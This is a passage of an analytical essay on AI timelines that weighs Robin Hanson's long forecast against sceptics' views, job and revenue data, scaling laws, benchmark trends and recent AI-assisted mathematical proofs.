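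Retrieval alone can't explain how the OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, because there was no answer to retrieve. The model was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and then added to it. That fits the view that culture and individual ability multiply each other's effects, which Hanson and Shapira could both accept. But a model can absorb from text in a single training run what people took many thousands of years to accumulate. So if Hanson is right that culture made the difference, that is a reason to expect a shorter wait.

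### What might be missing?

Many researchers think present methods will fall short of human-level AI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The question had no dates in it, though the result is often used to support long forecasts. Someone who expected one more important idea by 2028 would have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait until 2200. Turning the result into a date requires knowing what is missing from current approaches and how long it will take to find. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the question was asked, as developers have put much more effort into training models to reason.

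Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the most demanding answer in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI-safety researcher Abram Demski. He thinks a powerful mind needs a whole set of ideas about how to learn, which evolution found through an enormously rich search and people mostly haven't discovered. He thinks the main thing language models lack is the ability to form their own ideas. A child works out what a chair is largely on their own, he says, and only then attaches the word to it, while a language model picks up its concepts from what people have written. He adds that models need far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything a model knows could do much more with it.

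Benson-Tilsen's median for AGI is roughly 2075, with a 3 to 10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years of his forecast. He expects AI to keep getting better at many tasks but doesn't think this shows that it is on the way to general intelligence. He points out that search engines also brought a huge jump in what a computer could do, since a few keystrokes could produce an excellent poem, even though somebody else had written it.

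Demski answers that developers have already changed their methods twice when they needed to. A model trained only to imitate human text can't be expected to get much better than that text. In 2022 companies added training on human judgments of the model's answers, which raises the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024 they began rewarding long chains of reasoning that lead to a checkable result, which raises it again because nobody has to know the answer in advance.

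An attendee at an earlier live debate between the two compared this with whack-a-mole. Sceptics name a weakness, optimists suggest a fix, and a new weakness appears. After enough rounds, the optimists should expect more weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet. Demski accepts the comparison but not the conclusion, because researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. The AI also doesn't need to overcome every weakness before it can help with the search. These replies make a permanent halt unlikely, but they give little indication of how long the cycle of weaknesses and fixes will last.

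Yann LeCun, who led the work on the Bell Labs digit reader, has a more specific list. In talks he has said that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He wants to train neural networks to predict what will happen next in a scene at the level of objects and events rather than individual pixels. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He objects to language models in particular and would keep most of deep learning.

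The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for a bigger change. He says neural networks are good at picking up statistical patterns but unreliable at applying an abstract rule to cases unlike the ones they have seen. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules like those in older AI programs. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Scott Alexander, Marcus agreed that language models still had some room to improve and said the real dispute was whether that would be enough. He had offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029, but Musk never replied. Marcus's prediction would still be right if AGI arrived in 2032, so his scepticism about language models doesn't commit him to dates like Hanson's.

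It may also be hard to tell whether Marcus was right, because you could describe current models either as neural networks with tools or as the hybrids he asked for. They write and run ordinary computer programs while working on a problem, and some check their proofs with software that follows strict logical rules. Marcus complained that "deep learning based model" was too vague a term to bet on because it could include such hybrids.

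Ege Erdil, a forecaster who helped write the 2024 comparison of language models, focuses less on a single missing idea than on abilities that the models lack in practice. In 2025 his examples included working coherently on a long project and acting independently. He expected these abilities to come from much more computing power, data and practical experience, and thought AI would be able to do all remote work by about 2045.

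These four sceptics disagree about what is wrong, but all their dates are much earlier than Hanson's. Even Benson-Tilsen's median is about 75 years before 2150.

### How quickly could a new method arrive?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and estimates how long their replacement would take to arrive. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important advance should take about nine more years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance as large as deep learning should take about sixteen.

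He puts the chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years at 25%. This estimate assumes that today is a random moment in the period when transformers dominate. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of that period, in which case the nine years so far make up at least three-quarters of it and at most three years remain. In general, if a method has lasted *a* years, the chance of a successor within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance is about 25% within five years and 65% within thirty.

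The rule is crude, and Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how wrong it can be. The list has neural networks with several layers in 1967 and no other landmark until 2010. In 1975 the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1983, 27 years too early. Alexander answers that AI now has far more researchers and will soon have AI systems to help them, so he treats the estimate as an upper limit. That seems too strong for a rule with such large errors, but the extra researchers are a good reason to expect shorter gaps than in the 1970s.

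The number of advances matters more than the exact number of years between them. If human-level AI needs four ideas as important as deep learning, found one after another every sixteen years, it arrives around 2090. Arrival in 2150 at that pace would require about eight such ideas, or fourteen the size of the transformer. Benson-Tilsen could believe that so many are needed, but LeCun and Marcus seem unlikely to.

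A new method also has to spread. Past ones took very different times to get from an influential early paper to a major success:

| Method | Early paper | Major success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | ImageNet contest, 2012 | 26 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google Translate, 2016 | 19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
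| Step-by-step reasoning | 2022 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 2 |

The older methods had to wait for data and faster chips. Alexander argues that the next one won't, because the chips already exist and most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models. If language models stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try ideas they already have, and then progress at the old pace. The table partly supports him, but it includes only methods that succeeded, and nobody knows how many good ideas from 2015 or 2020 are still unproven.

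A few months may be optimistic, given what Gundlach and colleagues found. If the transformer's advantage was a factor of 8 on small models and a factor of hundreds on large ones, the next great idea may also look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing method, until somebody trains a large model with it. A laboratory with a hundred candidates can't afford to test each one at full size, so it could have the right idea for years without knowing it. Laboratories also have little reason to risk a full-size test while their current models are still improving.

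### Which gaps have closed?

Models have since overcome several of the weaknesses these researchers named. In the 2025 debate, Demski agreed with Benson-Tilsen that models failed on truly new problems. When Demski asked one for a new proof, it usually produced something plausible that assumed what it was supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the error harder to find. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came about a year later. The leading models have also mastered analogies in scrambled alphabets and small games whose rules they have to discover.

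Progress on LeCun's list has been uneven. Models now reason and plan well on problems with a clear goal, but much less well when running a business for weeks. Software that stores a model's notes and earlier reasoning has improved memory, and it helped greatly on the ARC Prize games. But the notes are kept outside the network, and the model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so it doesn't build up skill on the job as a new employee does. Robots can't reliably pick up an unfamiliar object, which suggests that LeCun was right about how hard the physical world would be.

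Leading models also still need huge amounts of data. BabyLM shows that researchers can reduce this need, and Demski notes that larger models generally learn more from each example, but nobody has trained a leading model on only as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen has said he would expect AGI much sooner if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often. It is difficult to judge whether a model has done this, because a computer can't check the worth of a concept the way it can check a proof.

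The remaining gaps may have a common cause. A system that learned quickly from a little experience, and kept what it learned, would probably be better at running a café, handling unfamiliar objects and forming its own concepts. If each major idea takes sixteen years on average, the chance of having such a system within 30 years is about 85% if it needs only one idea and about 12% if it needs four in sequence.

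## Do jobs and incomes show how far away human-level AI is?

Hanson prefers to judge AI progress by what people pay for rather than argue about which ideas are missing. In explaining his 2150 forecast, he ranked the contributors to the world economy by income. People earn by far the most, ordinary machinery is a distant second, computers are well behind that, and AI is last. AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. He thinks it will be time to worry about machines displacing people once that share is high.

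A demonstration shows the best a machine can do under conditions its makers chose. Customers' payments are harder to fake, because customers need the whole job done, including the dull parts. Suppose a program drafts excellent contracts, but a lawyer still has to find out what the client wants, check the draft and take the blame for mistakes. The program will be impressive to watch, but the client will still pay most of the money to the lawyer.

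In his Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson suggested as a milestone the point at which computers and software earn as much as human workers, but he would change his mind before then. In an exchange reproduced in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira asked what would alarm him, and Hanson named a substantial rise in the rate at which machines take over job tasks. He expected a matching jump in revenue at the companies selling the automation. He gave no percentage because he is looking for a departure from the trend.

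In 2022, Hanson also listed signs that might come earlier. If investors expected a revolution, they would bid up the computers best suited to the new technology, the shares of firms that owned the software, and the wages of people who could build it. At least one of these signs has since appeared, because rents on older Nvidia chips jumped this year.

### Twenty years of job ratings

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Scholl and Hanson looked for a departure from the trend in American jobs. They used O*NET, a database that describes occupations and rates how automated each is from one to five. They had 1,505 ratings of 832 kinds of job, made between 1999 and 2019, along with details such as pay, employment and the nature of the work.

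During a revolution in automation, the average rating should rise faster than before, different kinds of jobs should become automated, and perhaps the jobs that automate most should lose workers or pay. Scholl and Hanson found none of these. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained over half the variation in automation. The best predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which is much more typical of a bottling plant than of an office using new software. This feature predicted automation as well in 2019 as in 1999.

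In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly found little sign that job losses were accelerating in occupations that writers on automation had named as endangered.

The study by Scholl and Hanson could detect a change across the economy, but it would have had difficulty detecting one in a few occupations because it had fewer than two ratings per job over twenty years. The ratings also cover every kind of automation, and Hanson told AI Impacts that most automation has nothing to do with AI research.

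Raters' standards may also have changed between 1999 and 2019. A rater in 1999 might have given a four to an accounts clerk with a spreadsheet, while a rater in 2019, used to better software, might have given the same score to a clerk who did far less by hand. Hanson admits in *Automation*, a post on his blog, that if standards drifted like this, automation may have increased greatly without raising the average rating. There is slight evidence that it did, since jobs gained enough of the features that usually go with automation to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation, yet the reported ratings stayed flat.

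Drift in raters' standards matters less for the finding about which jobs are automated, because if every rater becomes stricter, all the scores fall together and the ranking of jobs stays the same. So the study is good evidence that the automation revolution many people announced in the 2010s had not begun by 2019.

It is much weaker evidence about the present, because the data end before GPT-3. In a note added in May 2025 to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reported that Scholl had included five more years of data and found little difference. Those years would cover the first chatbots but not the agents of 2026. Many of the newer ratings must also have been out of date already, because raters return to a job so rarely.

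### Large pipes and small pipes

In *This AI boom will also bust* (December 2016), Hanson explained how a technology could be impressive and still earn little. He asked readers to imagine an invention that improves only the largest pipes. It would make for dramatic demonstrations, but the economic gain would be modest because most of the value of pipes lies in the small ones.

He thought deep learning was an invention of this kind. Companies used it to make predictions from data, and it worked best with huge datasets and expensive specialists, which few companies had. A computer scientist had told him that most firms asking for advanced AI only needed to clean up their records and use linear regression, an old technique that fits a straight line to data. Firms that adopted the new methods because they were fashionable often got less value from them than they would have from the old ones.

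The argument depends on the cost of applying the technology to each new problem. Suppose an industry has 10 large prediction problems worth $2 million each and 8,000 small ones worth $10,000 each. The small ones are worth $80 million in total, four times as much as the large ones. If each application costs $200,000, only the large problems are worth tackling, but at $200 the small ones are too.

General chatbots have greatly reduced that cost. The developer trains the model once, and a customer can then use it to fix a spreadsheet formula or answer a complaint without collecting any data or hiring a specialist. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, more than a tool useful only for rare, large problems would have.

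Part of the comparison still holds, because people have to explain a task to a chatbot and check the result. If a task takes an employee ten minutes, but explaining it takes three and checking the result takes six, the chatbot saves one minute even if it answers instantly. The saving is much larger on a task that takes ten hours, provided the checking stays short. AI is therefore most valuable for long tasks that are quick to check, such as writing code that a programmer can check by running tests. Many office tasks are short, or take almost as long to check as to do.

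Hanson also set a standard for what would count as a revolution. He wrote that self-driving vehicles could displace most drivers within a few decades without exceeding the pace of past automation. For the change to be clearly new, another ten occupations as large as driving would have to be displaced in the same period. Ten years later, nothing close to that has happened, but his prediction that the boom "must soon bust" hasn't come true either.

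### Revenue, productivity and wages in 2026

AI companies' revenue is certainly no longer following its old trend. According to figures collected in a discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of $25 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's annual rate reached $47 billion in May. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, doubling in less than two months.

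The rest of the economy has changed much less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

This is hard to reconcile with what some workers report. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 produces 21% more per hour. If the whole workforce had made that gain over three years, AI alone would have added more than 6% a year to productivity.

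Scientists may use AI more than most people, and they may overestimate the time it saves. The survey also suggests that not all of the saved time leads to finished work. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI had helped them come up with ideas faster than they could test them.

Workers' share of income has fallen, though probably not because employers are paying AI companies instead of staff. In *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits were 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter. This put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they made up less than half.

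One percentage point of US national income is roughly $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales, at the rates above, are $72 billion, so even if every dollar had come out of American wages, wages' share of national income would have fallen by about a quarter of a point. The roughly $600 billion that companies are spending on data centres this year could have had a larger effect, because much of it becomes profit for chipmakers rather than pay for workers.

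Call centres should be among the first workplaces where AI replaces workers, since chatbots appear to be best at answering routine questions. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

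A fall of 5.3% in under three years is a reversal after a decade of growth, but at that pace it would take about 35 years to eliminate half the jobs. Nor are jobs falling everywhere. The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) cited an industry association's estimate that Philippine contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

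So half of Hanson's warning sign has appeared. Revenue has jumped at the companies that sell AI, but nobody has yet measured a matching jump in job automation. Customers may mostly be buying AI to help their existing workers, or the effect on jobs may take longer to arrive.

### How many doublings remain?

AI's share of income is still tiny, but it can grow quickly. If the world's income is $120 trillion a year and workers receive half of it, or $60 trillion, then OpenAI and Anthropic's $72 billion is 0.12% of world labour income. Reaching 10% would take $6 trillion, which is about 83 times as much, or about 6.4 doublings.

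The wait depends on how long each doubling takes. It also depends on wages, because the target moves up as labour income grows:

| AI revenue doubles every | Years to 10% if labour income stays flat | Years to 10% if labour income grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 3 |
| 1 year | 6 | 7 |
| 2 years | 13 | 15 |
| 5 years | 32 | 49 |
| 10 years | 64 | 215 |

OpenAI's annual rate of revenue grew from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion in February, which corresponds to the top row. If wages grow at 5% and AI's share takes a century to reach 10%, AI revenue would double only about every seven and a half years. Anyone who expects so long a wait therefore has to expect revenue growth to slow sharply, and soon.

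*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that if a few years of Tesla's sales growth were extended far enough, the company would take over the world economy. Extending Anthropic's growth is just as absurd. At 8,400% a year, its revenue would go from $47 billion to about $4 trillion in one year and exceed the world's income within two. Past revenue can't show where growth will stop, because that depends on what the technology can do and who needs it. But Hanson's own forecast also extends a trend, the slow rise in AI's share of income, and that trend has already broken.

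Falling prices are a deeper problem for his measure. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes work by economists who note that AI revenue understates the growth in what AI does, because the price of any given ability falls almost as fast as output rises. If AI took over work that now earns people $6 trillion, but competition cut the price to a tenth of the old wages, AI companies would collect only $600 billion. That is 1% of today's labour income, and AI revenue would reach it after only about three more doublings. AI's share of income could therefore stay low while machines did a large part of the world's work. Counting the tasks machines do would avoid this problem, but would require better job ratings than Scholl and Hanson had.

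### Would the warning come too late?

Shapira objects that even a perfect economic measure would give too little warning. He compares people waiting for jobs data to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution. The tigers might have had a few decades to notice that the human economy was growing faster, but a species takes hundreds of thousands of years to adapt by natural selection, so they would have needed to react when humans were still telling stories around campfires. He thinks people should instead watch how many kinds of problem AI can handle and how well it handles them. On this view, a driverless taxi that can navigate San Francisco is important evidence, even if few drivers have lost their jobs.

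Hanson replies that past accelerations in growth were visible while they were happening. He expects the next one to take something like five years rather than a weekend, and economists already track world growth closely. He concedes that someone watching the wrong numbers could miss it, just as an observer a million years ago who counted all mammals together would have overlooked the first humans. But he says people who care about when machines take most jobs are much less likely to miss it if they track jobs directly. He also doubts that an earlier warning would help much, since engineers can test and fix only systems that exist.

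Wages could be an especially misleading signal because they may be highest just before they fall. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that automation will probably raise wages until it passes some threshold, after which they could collapse suddenly. For example, if a machine takes over nine of a job's ten equally long tasks, the worker can spend all day on the tenth and get through ten times as much work. As long as customers want that much more, the worker becomes more valuable. Once the machine can also do the tenth task, an employer has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs.

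Hanson's measure handles this better than wages do, because the number of automated tasks would keep rising from one to nine. Revenue could still miss a very capable AI, because a laboratory that kept its best system for its own research would have no sales from it. Jobs data are a reasonable guide to when people will lose their jobs, but they give poor warning of superintelligence, which might appear inside one company.

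Early warnings can also be wrong. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, Shapira discusses his own failed forecast about unemployment. The failure fits his claim that jobs data lag behind AI's abilities, but it also shows how hard it is to predict when those abilities will have effects.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The related talk *What will be left for us to work on?* goes further, arguing that no laboratory milestone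 will suddenly put everyone out of work.

EconoFact notes that people have often taken longer than expected to develop the skills and products that make full use of a new technology. The automatic telephone exchange dates from 1892, yet almost thirty years later AT&T was the largest employer in America and still had human operators connecting calls.

If organisations are the main obstacle, income share is a bad measure of the distance to human-level AI. A low share in 2026 would show that companies are slow to reorganise, even though the machines might be close to human level. Hanson's slow historical trend would then partly reflect how long businesses take to change.

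Freelance work helps separate the two explanations, since a client can hand a project to an AI without reorganising anything. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (MIT FutureTech, April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Slow management can't explain those failures, because the models at the time were not good enough to do the whole job. Models have improved since, but the figure suggests that in early 2026 missing abilities were still holding AI back in much ordinary work.

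Slow adoption can also explain only so much. Companies have to reorganise around today's AI because, unlike a typical worker, it is very good at some tasks and very bad at others. An AI that could do everything a new remote employee does would require little more reorganisation than hiring a person. It could read the same instructions, join the same meetings and ask questions when it was unsure. Laws, licences and customers' preferences would still slow adoption, but firms would have a strong reason to use it, and new firms could start with only AI workers. So if human-level AI arrives, its share of the work should rise much faster than past technologies would suggest. Businesses still find AI very awkward to use, which is some evidence that it hasn't reached human level.

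In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner bet that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which is a good bet for them if they think their chance of winning is above 20%. They could lose even if human-level AI exists by 2033, because it would also have to spread through the economy in time.

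## Does the present boom differ from the earlier ones?

MacAskill and Moll's bet may take years to settle, but technical measurements already let us compare the present boom with the ones that failed. Earlier AI programs handled only narrow problems, often did much worse outside demonstrations, gained little from faster computers, and did almost nothing to speed up AI research.

| | 1960s | 1980s | 2020s |
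|---|---|---|---|
| Range of one system | A toy world or a single kind of puzzle | One specialist task | Most subjects that fit into text, code or images |
| Use outside demonstrations | Very little | Some profitable products, costly to maintain | Weekly use by more than a billion people |
| What more resources bought | A few more steps of search | More rules, and more conflicts between them | Better predictions of text, by an amount developers can forecast |
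| Help with AI research | Almost none | Almost none | Probably substantial, but hard to measure |

### One model for many subjects

DEC's XCON worked only on DEC's orders, and each new subject needed another system with its own rules. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared current models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The test's designers chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out industries such as government and real estate, so the result probably overstates the breadth of the models' abilities.

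Current models are still much less uneven than expert systems were. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best overall score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the six-point gap equals roughly five months of progress.

### What extra computing power buys

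A language model first learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in a document. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The score is 1.39 if that probability was one in four and 0.69 if it was one in two. The average score over a long text is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

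In 2020 a group that included the physicist Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. A common form is:

loss = E + A/C^α

Here C is training compute, while A and α are constants that researchers measure. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody could predict every next word. If, to use invented numbers, each tenfold increase in compute removed 10% of the loss above E, a hundredfold increase would remove 19% and a thousandfold increase 27%.

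A laboratory can therefore train several cheap models, plot the curve, and estimate how well an expensive one will predict text before paying for it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers in the earlier booms had no comparable way to forecast progress. A computer a thousand times as fast let a 1960s search program look only a few steps further ahead, and DARPA's planners in 1983 had no curve showing how much hardware a self-driving vehicle would need.

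But the curve predicts only a model's loss, not its abilities. Returns also diminish, since in this example each further 10% reduction in loss takes ten times as much computing as the one before. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. If the acceleration came only from bigger budgets, progress would slow sharply once spending stopped growing.

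Larger budgets explain only part of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training methods published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from each year, and trained small models on a selection of the pairings. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold in six years. Their largest training runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's computing, so they could easily have missed improvements to models that help only at large scale.

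Using AI has become cheaper too. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that cost $1,000 would cost about $6 two years later. Expert systems, by contrast, tended to get more expensive as customers added rules.

### Scores and task lengths

Epoch AI fixes two models on its index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places the others by their results on shared benchmarks. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Among models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above even the faster trend.

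These points are not equal units of ability, so the step from 130 to 150 may be larger or smaller than the step from 150 to 170. The scale also doesn't mark human level, so extending the line can't give a date for reaching it. The acceleration doesn't appear on every test. Epoch AI also looked at WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for odd problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Scores there rose at a steady pace, possibly because developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work.

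*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a more intuitive scale called the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, had models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not the model.

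METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction already felt much too conservative.

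The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) notes that it had few tasks long enough to test such a model, since most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

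An error in the doubling time affects the forecast more than an error in the starting point. Going from twelve hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is two and a half years at four months each and over four years at seven months each. The confidence interval for the starting point, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers only about fourteen months of progress at the faster rate. Both estimates extrapolate from software tasks with clear measures of success, and a model that fails half the time on those tasks is not a replacement for an employee.

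### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

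Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pre-training had not run out of gains, which seems right. A standard scaling law would have predicted a slowdown, so the speed-up also means that OpenAI either found better methods or increased its computing power very fast.

The factor of seven is less impressive because the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had hardly better pretraining than GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model from fourteen months earlier. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then released a backlog of ordinary human research all at once.

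If a backlog explains the recent steep slope, the average over the whole period is a better guide. From GPT-3.5's launch in late 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted lines average about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Results from a few more models should show whether the steep slope lasts, since a backlog would raise it only temporarily.

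Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed loss, openly available models still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall. OpenAI's models got much better from 2023 to late 2025 while their loss stayed flat.

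### The Riemann hypothesis and two hardness assumptions

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below a large number N never differs from the estimate given by a known formula by much more than the square root of N.

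The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the work also covers a broader family of functions and that a 76,000-line version is correct too.

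People did much of the work on this proof. Alpöge guided the approach, and others had built Lean and the mathematics the proof draws on. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude did some of the hardest work in the partnership, though the result doesn't show that a model working alone would have chosen the right approach.

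In October an internal Anthropic model had done more of the work on another problem. Computer scientists often show that a task is hard by proving that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a standard problem they believe cannot be solved quickly. One standard problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers usually assumed that no method has an exponent below 2. A second assumption was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps.

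Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, the model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. The result has no practical benefit. Ignoring constant factors, a list of a million numbers would need about 1% fewer steps, and a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the work halved. But the refutations are a large loss for theory, because researchers had based many other hardness results on the two assumptions.

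Developers had less control over these results than over the demonstrations of earlier booms. IBM chose the 49 sentences its machine would translate in 1954, and Winograd scripted the famous dialogue about blocks. Anthropic could not make the Riemann hypothesis easier, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. But successes reach the news more often than failures do. Mathematics also suits present training methods best, because a formal proof is the easiest kind of work to check.

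### AI as a researcher on AI

The hope that AI would improve AI is old. Lenat designed Eurisko, the program that caught the young Hanson's attention, to find new rules of thumb, including rules for finding other rules. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

Whether that happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose people need 12 months to make the first advance, and each advance doubles the speed of research. If each advance takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Any number of further advances would fit within four years of the start, though some resource would run out first. If each advance takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27,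 so progress slows even though AI helps more each time.

Computing power complicates the loop, because some improvements, like the transformer, are worth far more in large training runs than in small ones. A laboratory with many automated researchers but no extra chips would gain less from such ideas than the historical record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, guessing that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, during which their computing power grows little. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

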